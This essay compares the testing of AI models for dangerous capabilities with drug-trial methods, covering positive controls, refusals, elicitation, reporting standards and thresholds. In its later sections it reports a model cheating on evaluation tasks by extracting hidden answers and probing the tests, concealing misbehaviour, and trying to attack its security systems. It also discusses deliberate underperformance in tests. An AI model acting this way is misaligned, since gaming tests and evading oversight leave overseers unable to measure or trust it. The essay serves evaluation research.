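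A developer testing its own model for a dangerous ability also has little incentive to look for faults in the test, because broken tools, poor prompts and refusals all lower the score, and a low score is the reassuring result. A fault that makes every attempt fail adds no variation between attempts, so the spread of the results would not reveal it.

When a trial compares a new drug with an old one and has no placebo group, the FDA looks for indirect evidence. It checks whether earlier trials of similar design regularly showed the old drug beating placebo, and whether the investigators ran the new trial as carefully, with similar patients, doses and measurements. An odd result in the old drug's group is a warning. If an antibiotic that normally cures 80% of patients cures 95%, many of the patients in the trial probably didn't need it.

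### Proven drugs that fail to beat placebo

This indirect evidence is weak for depression, where many patients improve on placebo and the drugs' effects are modest. In a debate, *Is It Always Unethical to Use a Placebo in a Clinical Trial?* (Stang, Hense and colleagues, 2005), Erick Turner and Martin Tramèr cite FDA records on nine approved antidepressants. Of 92 groups of patients who took one at an approved dose, 47 did not do significantly better than patients on placebo.

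In 12 of the trials, a new antidepressant outperformed an older one. All 12 also had a placebo group, and in four of them neither drug beat placebo. Without the placebo groups, all 12 trials would have looked like good evidence that the new drug works.

FDA staff found much the same in a larger set of trials. In *Exploratory Analyses of Efficacy Data From Major Depressive Disorder Trials*, Khin, Chen and colleagues (2011) examined 81 trials of drugs and doses that psychiatrists widely accept as effective, and found that only 53% of the trials succeeded.

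Low statistical power is probably part of the explanation. The drugs' average advantage was 2.5 points on a standard depression scale. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, a trial with 100 patients per group has only about a 60% chance of detecting that advantage. But Khin and colleagues found that larger trials did not seem to succeed more often, and that the drugs' advantage over placebo shrank over the 25 years even as trials grew. They could not say why, though trials with more severely ill patients tended to show larger effects.

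Stang and colleagues reply to Turner and Tramèr that the share of significant trials is a poor measure of whether a drug works, and that researchers should pool the trials instead. Pooling is the better way to judge whether a drug works, as the history of streptokinase shows. But researchers cannot learn from pooling old trials whether a particular new trial, with no placebo group, could have detected an effect.

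The simplest safeguard is a trial with three groups, which receive the new drug, an established drug and placebo. If the established drug beats placebo, the trial could detect an effective drug (it had "assay sensitivity"), so a poor result for the new drug counts against it. If neither drug beats placebo, the trial provides little evidence about either.

The placebo group also matters for detecting harms. In one trial, patients taking the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) had five times as many heart attacks as those taking another painkiller, naproxen. The trial had no placebo group, and naproxen may protect the heart, so nobody could tell whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The manufacturer withdrew rofecoxib four years later, after a placebo-controlled trial.

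### Patients who leave the plan

Even with the right groups, investigators have to decide whether to include patients who stop treatment. An intention-to-treat analysis includes them, and a per-protocol analysis leaves them out. Either analysis can give a wrong result in cases where the other is sound.

Suppose the old drug cures 60% of patients, the new one cures 50%, and 30% recover untreated. There are 100 patients in each group.

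- If 20 patients in each group, chosen by chance, never start treatment, an intention-to-treat analysis finds cure rates of 54% and 46%. The true gap of 10 points has shrunk to 8. A per-protocol analysis gets it right.
- If nobody leaves the old drug's group but 20 patients leave the new drug's group because it isn't helping them, a per-protocol analysis finds 50 cures among the remaining 80. That is 62.5%, so the worse drug looks better. If the 20 who left don't recover, an intention-to-treat analysis gets it right.

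If the two analyses agree, the result probably doesn't depend on who dropped out. Otherwise, it depends on an assumption about the missing patients. This matters in depression research, where an average of 33% of patients dropped out of the trials that Khin and colleagues examined. Their analysis used each patient's last recorded score, so for patients who left early, it may have used a score from before the drug had time to work.

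Many researchers have claimed equivalence without any of these precautions. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* cites a review of 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that claimed two treatments were equivalent. In 67% of them, the only basis for the claim was that a test had found no significant difference, and a quarter of the trials had 20 or fewer patients per group.

### How to show that a drug lacks a side effect

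When evaluators hope to find no capability, their evaluation most resembles a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular harm. The FDA advises that such trials should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the harm, because otherwise investigators cannot know that they would have noticed it.

Drug companies routinely check that a trial could detect one particular heart risk. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a stretch of the heartbeat visible on an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to a dangerous rhythm. *The thorough QT/QTc study* (Darpo, 2010) describes the standard trial, in which healthy volunteers take the new drug, a placebo, or a positive control, which is a drug that reliably produces the effect, usually the antibiotic moxifloxacin. Investigators make the trial large enough to exclude a lengthening of more than 10 milliseconds. They also usually give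 some volunteers much more of the new drug than patients would take, to see what happens under worse conditions than they expect.

If moxifloxacin lengthens the QT interval and the new drug does not, the null result is informative. If neither drug lengthens it, something is wrong with the trial.

### Positive controls for AI

Evaluators can use a positive control, which means giving the same test to a person or model that has the capability. If a skilled person succeeds with the same instructions and tools, the task is solvable and the scoring accepts a correct answer. Testing a capable model also checks the software that carries out the model's commands. A model that normally solves 30% of such tasks would fail ten in a row by chance less than 3% of the time, so if that happens, the evaluators should look for a fault before they report anything about the model being evaluated.

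The control's ability should be close to the level that would cause concern. If a world-class hacker solves every task, the tasks are solvable, but the test could still be too hard to detect the ability that would turn a beginner into a competent attacker. It also helps to test a model that clearly lacks the ability. If that model passes, the answers may have leaked into its training data, or the scoring may be too generous.

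Uplift studies could include a third group that gets help almost certain to work, such as an experienced tutor. The Active Site trial had no such group. If it had, and the tutored novices had also failed to finish in eight weeks, the trial would have shown mainly that eight weeks was too short.

Success with a positive control does not show that testers elicited the new model's full capability, because prompts and tools that work well with the control model may work poorly with the new one.

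### A refusal is not an inability

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also add filters that block them. A model that knows the answer but refuses to give it scores zero, just like one that doesn't know, but an attacker who gets past the refusal can still get the answer.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that developers should publish two sets of results. Tests run before safeguards are added, on a version that refuses nothing, estimate what someone could do with the unprotected model, and tests run afterward estimate what they could do with ordinary access.

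Bowen and colleagues use chemistry questions to illustrate the difference between refusing to answer and being unable to. On multiple-choice questions, which the models almost never refused, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75%. The researchers then rewrote some of the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe. GPT-4o complied with about half of these and o1 with only 10% to 15%. Someone who looked only at the open-ended requests might have concluded that o1 knew much less chemistry than GPT-4o.

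If a model is incapable even without safeguards, a developer may be able to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If it is capable but reliably refuses, the developer has to keep the weights secret and guard against people who trick the model into answering. The conclusion still depends on what score is considered too high. Bowen and colleagues treat 60% on the chemistry questions as too high in one version of their example and 80% as acceptable in another. Under the second version, every model they tested is acceptable.

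A review of company practice in early 2025 found that few developers reported both sets of results. Some developers used terms such as "low-refusal" without saying how often the model still refused, and models that Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. An evaluator can avoid this confusion by reporting refusals separately from failed attempts, much as a trial should report how many patients took the drug.

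### How hard did the testers try?

Even after its refusals are removed, a model may do badly because its instructions are unclear, it has no web browser, or nobody wrote software that lets it work through a long task in steps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) says testers should keep improving the prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and further work brings little gain. They should then document what they did and let independent reviewers read the transcripts.

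How much effort a test needs depends on the attacker. A few good prompts may be a fair test of what an unskilled person could get from a model. A government could do far more, and may have training data that the testers lack.

The most demanding method is to train the model further on the dangerous task itself. A former OpenAI employee argues for this in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, saying that testing only the general-purpose version underestimates the risk. At the time, OpenAI was the only company that had committed to such tests, and it was unclear from its public reports whether it was doing them. One commenter objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because people later build better software around it. The author agreed, but replied that companies sometimes have specialised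 versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

OpenAI later did such tests on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights it planned to publish. Anyone would be able to download and retrain the model, so OpenAI first retrained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology and hacking. It then checked whether the retrained model reached the "High" level of danger in its safety policy, and concluded that it did not.

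METR reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to report refusal rates before and after the retraining, and to distinguish failures caused by refusal from those caused by inability. OpenAI responded with results for a version trained only to stop refusing. Several other recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests, so the ProtocolQA result could determine whether a model counted as High. At METR's suggestion, OpenAI added training data that resembled the test more closely.

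OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counted eight, including five of the six urgent ones. The sixth urgent recommendation was to publish clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Medical registries let outsiders compare a trial's plan with its result, but nobody outside OpenAI could make that comparison here.

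The review is good evidence that OpenAI made a real effort, but weaker evidence that the effort was sufficient. OpenAI asked only for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. It also assumed an attacker with limited resources, which excludes, for example, a biology company that retrains the model at great expense and publishes the improved version. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its post. METR says it changed none of its conclusions, but it removed a reference to an earlier draft of OpenAI's paper at the company's request.

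### The template for inability arguments

Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what is now the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wanted developers to spell out each step of the reasoning from a low test score to a claim of safety. They borrowed the safety case, which engineers use in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their template uses cyberattacks as its example and is for an inability argument, which claims that a model could not do serious harm even with no safeguards.

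1. Developers list the ways in which an attacker could use the model, and concentrate on the easiest. For instance, the model might enable someone with no technical training to attack critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. If it can't help with the easiest attacks, it probably can't help with harder ones.
2. They choose proxy tasks, such as exercises in which the solver has to break into a system and find a hidden string of characters. They set the threshold by measuring how well novices and apprentices do without the model.
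3. They decide how to test the model, whether alone, with a person overseeing it, or as an assistant to people doing the tasks.
4. They show that the scores stayed below the threshold, and that the testers did not miss abilities through lack of effort or because the model underperformed on purpose.

Each step needs its own evidence. Developers might cite expert opinion to support the choice of attacks, experiments with people for the threshold, and outside review for the testing. The template also requires them to list "defeaters", or reasons why a step might fail. Goemans and colleagues' examples include secret attack methods unknown to the developers and commercial pressure to pick tasks that the model does badly.

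They admit that the template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest that probabilities might be better. For example, if an argument has five independent steps and each is 95% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only about 77%.

In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a summary for general readers, AISI says the argument is good for models with low enough capabilities but becomes less convincing as scores approach the threshold. Near the threshold, even a small error in the evaluation can change the conclusion. Suppose the threshold is 50%, one model scores 10% and another scores 45%. If better prompts would add 10 points, only the second model would cross the threshold. The same is true if the developers set the threshold 10 points too high, or if real attacks are slightly easier than the proxy tasks.

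Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds for this reason. AISI adds that developers of more capable models will need other arguments, such as evidence that safeguards prevent misuse. Developers who rely on safeguards will still need some inability claims, because they have to show that the model can't cause harm on its own initiative.

### When the model breaks the rules

Models that cheat are a problem for AI evaluators, much as patients who depart from the protocol are for trial investigators. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

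METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would check. The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Scoring of attempts with cheating | Nearest equivalent in a drug trial | Time horizon | 95% interval |
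|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | Counting patients who leave the plan as uncured | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | Per-protocol analysis | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | Counting every cure, however the patient got it | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The remaining data could hardly distinguish a horizon of two working days from one of several working years.

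METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how well a model does honest work. It is less suitable for ruling out a dangerous ability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Counting those attempts as successes could overstate the model's ability, since the trick worked only because the test had a flaw. But finding such flaws is itself a hacking skill, so an evaluator worried about cyberattacks should not simply score it as zero.

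METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement may well be right, but the time-horizon test contributed little to it, and METR could not fully check the benchmark scores. METR also points out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

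### A model that underperforms on purpose

A drug's chemistry is the same in or out of a trial, but a language model may respond to signs in its instructions that it is being tested. It could then perform below its ability (researchers call this sandbagging), for example because a high score would lead to restrictions.

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of deliberately underperforming. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol does not report any instances of this, but it says that the model often reasoned about the test environment and sometimes concealed misbehaviour.

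A positive control cannot rule out sandbagging, because another model's success doesn't show whether this one is withholding an ability. More attempts don't help either, because the bounds from repeated failure assume that each attempt reflects what the model can do. If it doesn't, 299 failures are no better evidence of inability than one. Further training is the best of the safeguards described here, because it pushes the model directly towards correct solutions and makes a hidden ability harder to withhold. But it can fail if the examples are poor, or if what the model learns from them does not carry over to new tasks.

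METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating it saw was so obvious, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since they may have learned to avoid detection. The argument is reasonable, but it means that a clean record could come from a model that behaves well or from one that hides its misbehaviour. METR says that distinguishing the two would take deep access to a developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't get in an ordinary evaluation before release.

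### How long a negative result lasts

A null result about a drug stays relevant as long as patients take the same drug in the same way. A model may keep the same weights after release, but people write better software to run it, connect it to new tools and find better prompts. A result from before release describes the model only with the software, tools and prompts available at the time.

METR has faced the related question of whether a result for one model also covers its successors. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it relied partly on its earlier finding that small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to pose certain risks. It carried this finding over on the condition that nothing important had changed in what the model could access, how it was built or what its training rewarded. This condition resembles the constancy assumption in non-inferiority trials. But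 METR also tested the new model, and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes. By June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was about four times as long even on the strictest scoring, though METR had revised its tasks in the meantime.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the safety case in other industries as a document that engineers maintain from the start of a system's development until it is decommissioned. Goemans and colleagues build this into their template by asking developers to watch for new kinds of attack after release, state in advance when they will revise the argument, and have a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. They acknowledge that a company will be reluctant to withdraw a product that people pay for, and that harm could come faster than anyone can respond.

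A developer cannot withdraw a model with published weights, such as gpt-oss-120b, because people can keep and share their copies. A developer who publishes weights based on a negative result is therefore also relying on a prediction about what people will be able to do with the model years later, which the original test's confidence interval does not cover.

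## What do developers' reports claim when a model stays below a danger threshold?

Developers usually announce negative results in a model report, and outsiders can judge them only from what the developers chose to include. Medical journals address this problem with a reporting standard called CONSORT. The nearest counterpart in AI is STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports), which dates from August 2025. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies (*STREAM (ChemBio)*, 2025).

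### What STREAM requires

STREAM covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that test a model's chemical and biological abilities. It has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test relates to (three), how the test was built and graded (nine), elicitation (three), the model's scores (three), the scores of people or another point of comparison (five), and the interpretation of the results (five). A report earns 1 point for each criterion it satisfies, 0.5 if it only meets a stated minimum, and 0 otherwise.

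The information has to be in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for experts' scores that appear only in the benchmark's own paper. Developers may leave out dangerous details without penalty if an independent body, such as a national AI institute, confirms that it has seen them.

STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a developer could run a useless test, describe it fully and get full marks. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against using the scores to judge whether a model is safe.

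Several criteria matter especially for negative findings. The first concerns "rule-in" and "rule-out" thresholds, scores that would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full marks, developers must state and justify these scores and say whether they set them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues want thresholds set beforehand, but developers lose no points for admitting they chose one afterwards, whereas a drug regulator would reject a margin chosen after the trial.

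Developers must also report a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and the number of runs. They must list the prompting methods, tools and software they used to elicit the model's capabilities. For full marks, they must add details such as time limits, sampling settings and any extra training. They must also state which safeguards were active. OpenAI's o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, so testers can't assume that removing safeguards will improve a model's score.

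Finally, developers must say what evidence would have changed their conclusion. For full marks, they must also say whether they registered this publicly or with a credible outsider. In McCaslin and colleagues' invented example, a model moves to a higher risk rating if it meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is outscoring the average expert on two or more benchmarks, and another is raising novices' success rate by at least 30 percentage points.

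Such a rule is falsifiable but can still be lax. A model that met only those two conditions would keep its lower rating. For comparison, the Active Site team planned their trial to detect an increase of 21.6 points.

### Working through a 60% threshold

In another invented example, a developer plans to give a model a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Before testing, the developer registers with an outside body that it will treat a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, as strong evidence against expert-level ability. Picking an answer from a list is probably much easier than helping someone in a real laboratory, so a model that does worse than undergraduates on the test presumably lacks the harder skill. A score of 60% or more would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and the developer would test further.

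The reasoning is sound, but the rule has no stated error rate. Suppose the test has 50 questions, drawn at random from a large pool, and the model's true score on the whole pool is 60%. By chance, it would score below 60% on the test about 44% of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing such a model at or below 5%, the developer would have to require a score of 46% or less. With 200 questions, the cutoff would be 54%.

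The choice of interval also matters, and McCaslin and colleagues leave it to the evaluators. In one of their sample reports, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%, entirely below 60%. But the interval appears to reflect only how much the score varied between runs of the same questions. If the test had 48 questions, each marked right or wrong, uncertainty about the choice of questions could widen the interval to between 33% and 61%.

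Elicitation could also change whether a model scores below the threshold. In the same sample report, better software around the model raises its score to 52.6%, which would still be below a 60% threshold. Adding higher limits on computation and taking the best of five attempts raises the score to 63.7%. A developer who stopped after improving the software could truthfully report that the model had scored below the threshold. STREAM therefore requires developers to report results under different conditions or state that they didn't test any.

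### What three reports left out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of spring 2025. All three came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it.

Reed and colleagues counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading. Sixteen of the 23 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met any of the other seven, even partly.

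The reports covered any single test less thoroughly. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, but only eight of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. For their best-described tests, Anthropic's report at least partly met 11 of 23 criteria and Google DeepMind's met five of 19.

The seven unmet criteria include a full description of elicitation and concrete conditions that would have falsified the conclusion. A reader needs both to judge how strongly a low score supports that conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, but not how it would combine the results into a higher or lower rating.

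One of the cases Reed and colleagues examined is a null result. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot experiments. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling, in which case it lacked the assay sensitivity to detect o3's improvement over o1.

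Another case concerns a missing comparison. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' published scores, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. (On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version.)

The audit's three authors also helped write STREAM, and they accept that other people could grade some items differently. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them. They had the impression that reports had become more detailed over time, and recommended repeating the audit on newer ones.

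### When does a low score rule anything out?

STREAM draws heavily on Righetti's 2024 checklist. That year he also examined OpenAI's case for releasing o1-preview. OpenAI had concluded that the model could help experts plan a biological attack but could not meaningfully help novices, because they would still lack laboratory skills. If OpenAI had concluded that the model could meaningfully help novices, its own policy would have required stronger safeguards before release.

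OpenAI's evidence about laboratory skills came from three multiple-choice tests. Righetti argued that a test rules out a capability only if it is clearly easier than the real task and the model clearly fails it.

| Test | Clearly easier than coaching a novice? | Did o1-preview clearly fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Yes | No. It scored 81%, and experts with web search scored about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Plausibly, but OpenAI published no example questions | Unclear. It scored 69%, with no expert score for comparison |
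| Cloning Scenarios (planning how to copy and join DNA) | No | It scored 39%, well below experts' 60%, but without the DNA software that experts used |

None of the tests clearly met both conditions. Righetti concluded only that these tests could not show whether o1-preview was dangerous.

Failing a test is strong evidence that a model is harmless only if the test is easy. Suppose 95% of models that could coach a novice would pass an easy test, and so would 40% of models that couldn't. A harmless model is then 12 times as likely to fail as a dangerous one (60% against 5%), which is a likelihood ratio of 12. Now suppose 30% of the dangerous models and 2% of the harmless ones would pass a hard test. A harmless model is then only 1.4 times as likely to fail (98% against 70%). Passing the hard test is stronger evidence of danger, because a dangerous model is 15 times as likely to pass it as a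 harmless one, compared with about 2.4 times for the easy test.

Failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks a capability, and passing a hard test is good evidence that the model has it. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and developers are left with harder ones, where failure is only weak evidence that the capability is missing. Developers can then no longer rule the capability out, even if nobody has shown that the model has it.

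### "Cannot rule out", "treat as" and "does not cross"

Developers now use several phrases for where a model stands in relation to a threshold, and each needs different evidence.

| Wording | Example | Evidence the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Meets" the threshold | Astra, cyberattacks, September 2026 | Demonstrations of the capability |
| "Cannot rule out" | Astra, cyberattacks, August 2026 | Results too strong or too uncertain to exclude it |
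| "Treat as having" | Claude Opus 5, known chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus a decision to take precautions |
| "Does not cross" | Claude Opus 5, automated AI research | An upper limit on ability that is below the threshold |
| Less capable than an earlier model | Claude Sonnet 5, automated AI research | A fair comparison, and sound evidence about the earlier model |

OpenAI changed its wording about Astra twice in less than a month. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", a level above "High" in its safety policy. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI cited internal evaluations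 and expert assessments but gave no scores.

OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It also planned to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said preliminary evidence suggested Astra "may meet" the threshold.

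By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

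This is much better evidence than the August statement contained, because a working attack proves that the model can produce one, while a failed attempt leaves open whether it can. But the definition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI describes only a few, so OpenAI still had to use judgement to conclude that Astra was Critical.

The September post also reports a null result. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI's description doesn't include the number of tests. The 56% could come from as few as nine tests, and if Astra made no attempt in nine tests, the upper limit on its true rate would be 28%. A hundred tests without an attempt would lower that limit to 3%.

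Developers gave models precautionary ratings before Astra. OpenAI says that in February it released the first model it "treated as" High in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 reports that the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to need the stricter safeguards it calls ASL-3. Anthropic released the model with those safeguards.

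Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It had made the same judgement about Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but called it much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so a model below CB-2 can still be dangerous.

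Other claims compare the model with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes overall that the model does not advance beyond the company's most capable one. Anthropic also concludes that Claude Sonnet 5 has not reached the threshold for automating AI research, because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

A comparison with another model is easier to test than an absolute limit, and a lower score on every test is decent evidence of lower ability. But if the earlier judgement about Mythos 5 was wrong, the judgement about Sonnet 5 may be wrong too. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which comparisons with ever more capable models obscure how capable all the models have become. This effect resembles biocreep.

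### Which assumption comes first?

The rule "treat the capability as present until we can rule it out" has the form of a non-inferiority test, the one-sided version of an equivalence test. Developers who follow it assume that the model is at or above the threshold unless good evidence shows otherwise, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that the capability is absent. "Cannot rule out" therefore means that the evidence was not good enough to show that the model is below the threshold.

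The difference is greatest when results are uncertain. In this invented example, the threshold is a score of 60%.

| Score and 95% interval | If developers assume the capability is present | If developers assume it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (42% to 52%) | Ruled out | Not found |
| 57% (50% to 64%) | Cannot rule it out, so add safeguards | Not found, so release as usual |
| 68% (63% to 73%) | Add safeguards | Add safeguards |

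Both descriptions of the middle result are accurate, but they lead to opposite decisions. As in drug trials, the first assumption also gives developers a reason to avoid small, noisy tests, because an inconclusive result means extra safeguards. Faults that lower every score, such as broken tools or refusals, still benefit the developer by making the model look less capable.

A developer that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability has not shown that the model has it. Concluding that it does is the same mistake as calling a drug inferior because a trial failed to show non-inferiority. OpenAI's August statement about Astra left the question open, and the company needed more evidence to settle it.

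The wording also resembles an equivalence test but lacks its guarantee. A drug company that fails to show non-inferiority has missed a numerical margin at a known error rate. OpenAI's definition of Critical has no numerical threshold or error rate, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence must be for the company to rule that level out.

### Who has to prove what?

The choice of assumption decides who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, contrast Righetti's position with that of Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Miotti and Wasil point out that many high-risk industries already work this way. Ideally, developers would prove that they understand how a model reaches its conclusions. They acknowledge that nobody can currently do this, and suggest that broader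 risk assessments might be used to check whether risks stay below set levels.

Righetti assumes that someone will have to convince policymakers that a model is dangerous. Pausing development or locking down a model harms both the company and the people who would have benefited. He therefore wants tests in which success would persuade sceptics, such as a trial in which novices try to make a fairly harmless virus with or without AI. The Active Site trial, which he later worked on, was a simplified version of this. He warned that without such tests, models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on.

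The main worry about Miotti and Wasil's position is that developers may never be able to meet the burden. Wu and colleagues' theorem shows that no amount of testing from outside can exclude a rare, hidden behaviour. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe. If "not ruled out" counted as "dangerous", every model would be rated dangerous, and one that fails beginners' exercises would get the same rating as one that breaks into well-protected browsers.

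This worry is justified if the threshold is zero, but less so if the threshold is a stated level of ability. Evaluators can't show that a model will never succeed at a task, but 299 independent failures are enough to rule out a 1% success rate. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American think tank CSIS, offers one basis for a threshold above zero. It counts a capability as dangerous only if it materially weakens a barrier on a credible path to harm, so an impressive score alone is not enough.

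How much doubt should trigger a precaution also depends on the precaution's cost. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a danger whose damage would be 100 times the safeguard's cost. The safeguard is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A measure that costs ten times as much, perhaps a long pause, is worthwhile only if the chance exceeds 10%. An inconclusive result can therefore justify closer monitoring without justifying a ban. OpenAI's first response to its finding about Astra fits this reasoning, since the company tightened security and paused some work but did not abandon the model.

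Both sides still need a numerical threshold, because affirmative evidence of safety has to show that risk is below some level and a persuasive test of danger has to show that it is above one. Righetti asked whether a 5% success rate among novices would warrant drastic action, or whether it would take 50%.

### Registering tests and publishing unwelcome results

A developer could make its conclusions more credible by registering the threshold, tests, number of runs and elicitation effort before seeing any scores. In McCaslin and colleagues' example, the developer sends its conditions to the British and American AI institutes, much as Vaccaro and colleagues propose for uplift studies. This keeps dangerous details private but lets someone outside the company compare the results with the plan.

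A developer that trusts no outsider with the plan could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the text but would change if anyone altered it. An auditor could later use the hash to check that the plan had not been changed. The developer would also have to disclose how many plans it had hashed, because otherwise it could hash several and reveal only the most convenient.

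Some developers may resist fixed rules because they weigh many kinds of evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk than expected, which developers could revise as they learned more. Anthropic has moved further from fixed rules. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, its policy since February 2026 has put less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. An overall assessment can draw on more evidence, but it is harder to register because no single result would contradict it.

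Release schedules are another obstacle. OpenAI made its first announcement about Astra after running evaluations "over the past few days" and reaching a conclusion the night before. McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier releases in which staff had only days or hours to consider the results, and STREAM asks developers to state how long they had. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a section on "evaluation integrity under time pressure".

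Developers could save time by registering one set of tests and thresholds for several models and dating any amendments. The plan would also have to specify which version of a model counts. A near-final version of o1-preview scored 74.5% on ProtocolQA, and the final one scored 81%. With a rule-out threshold of 78%, only the near-final version would have been cleared.

Registration would also expose selective reporting. Drug companies have an incentive to withhold null results, but selective reporting in danger testing probably works the other way, because developers have an incentive to publish null results and withhold high scores. In the sample report where a model averages 47.3%, the standard deviation between runs is 8.2 points. The lowest of ten runs would typically be about 35%, so a developer who reported only that run would make the model look much less capable.

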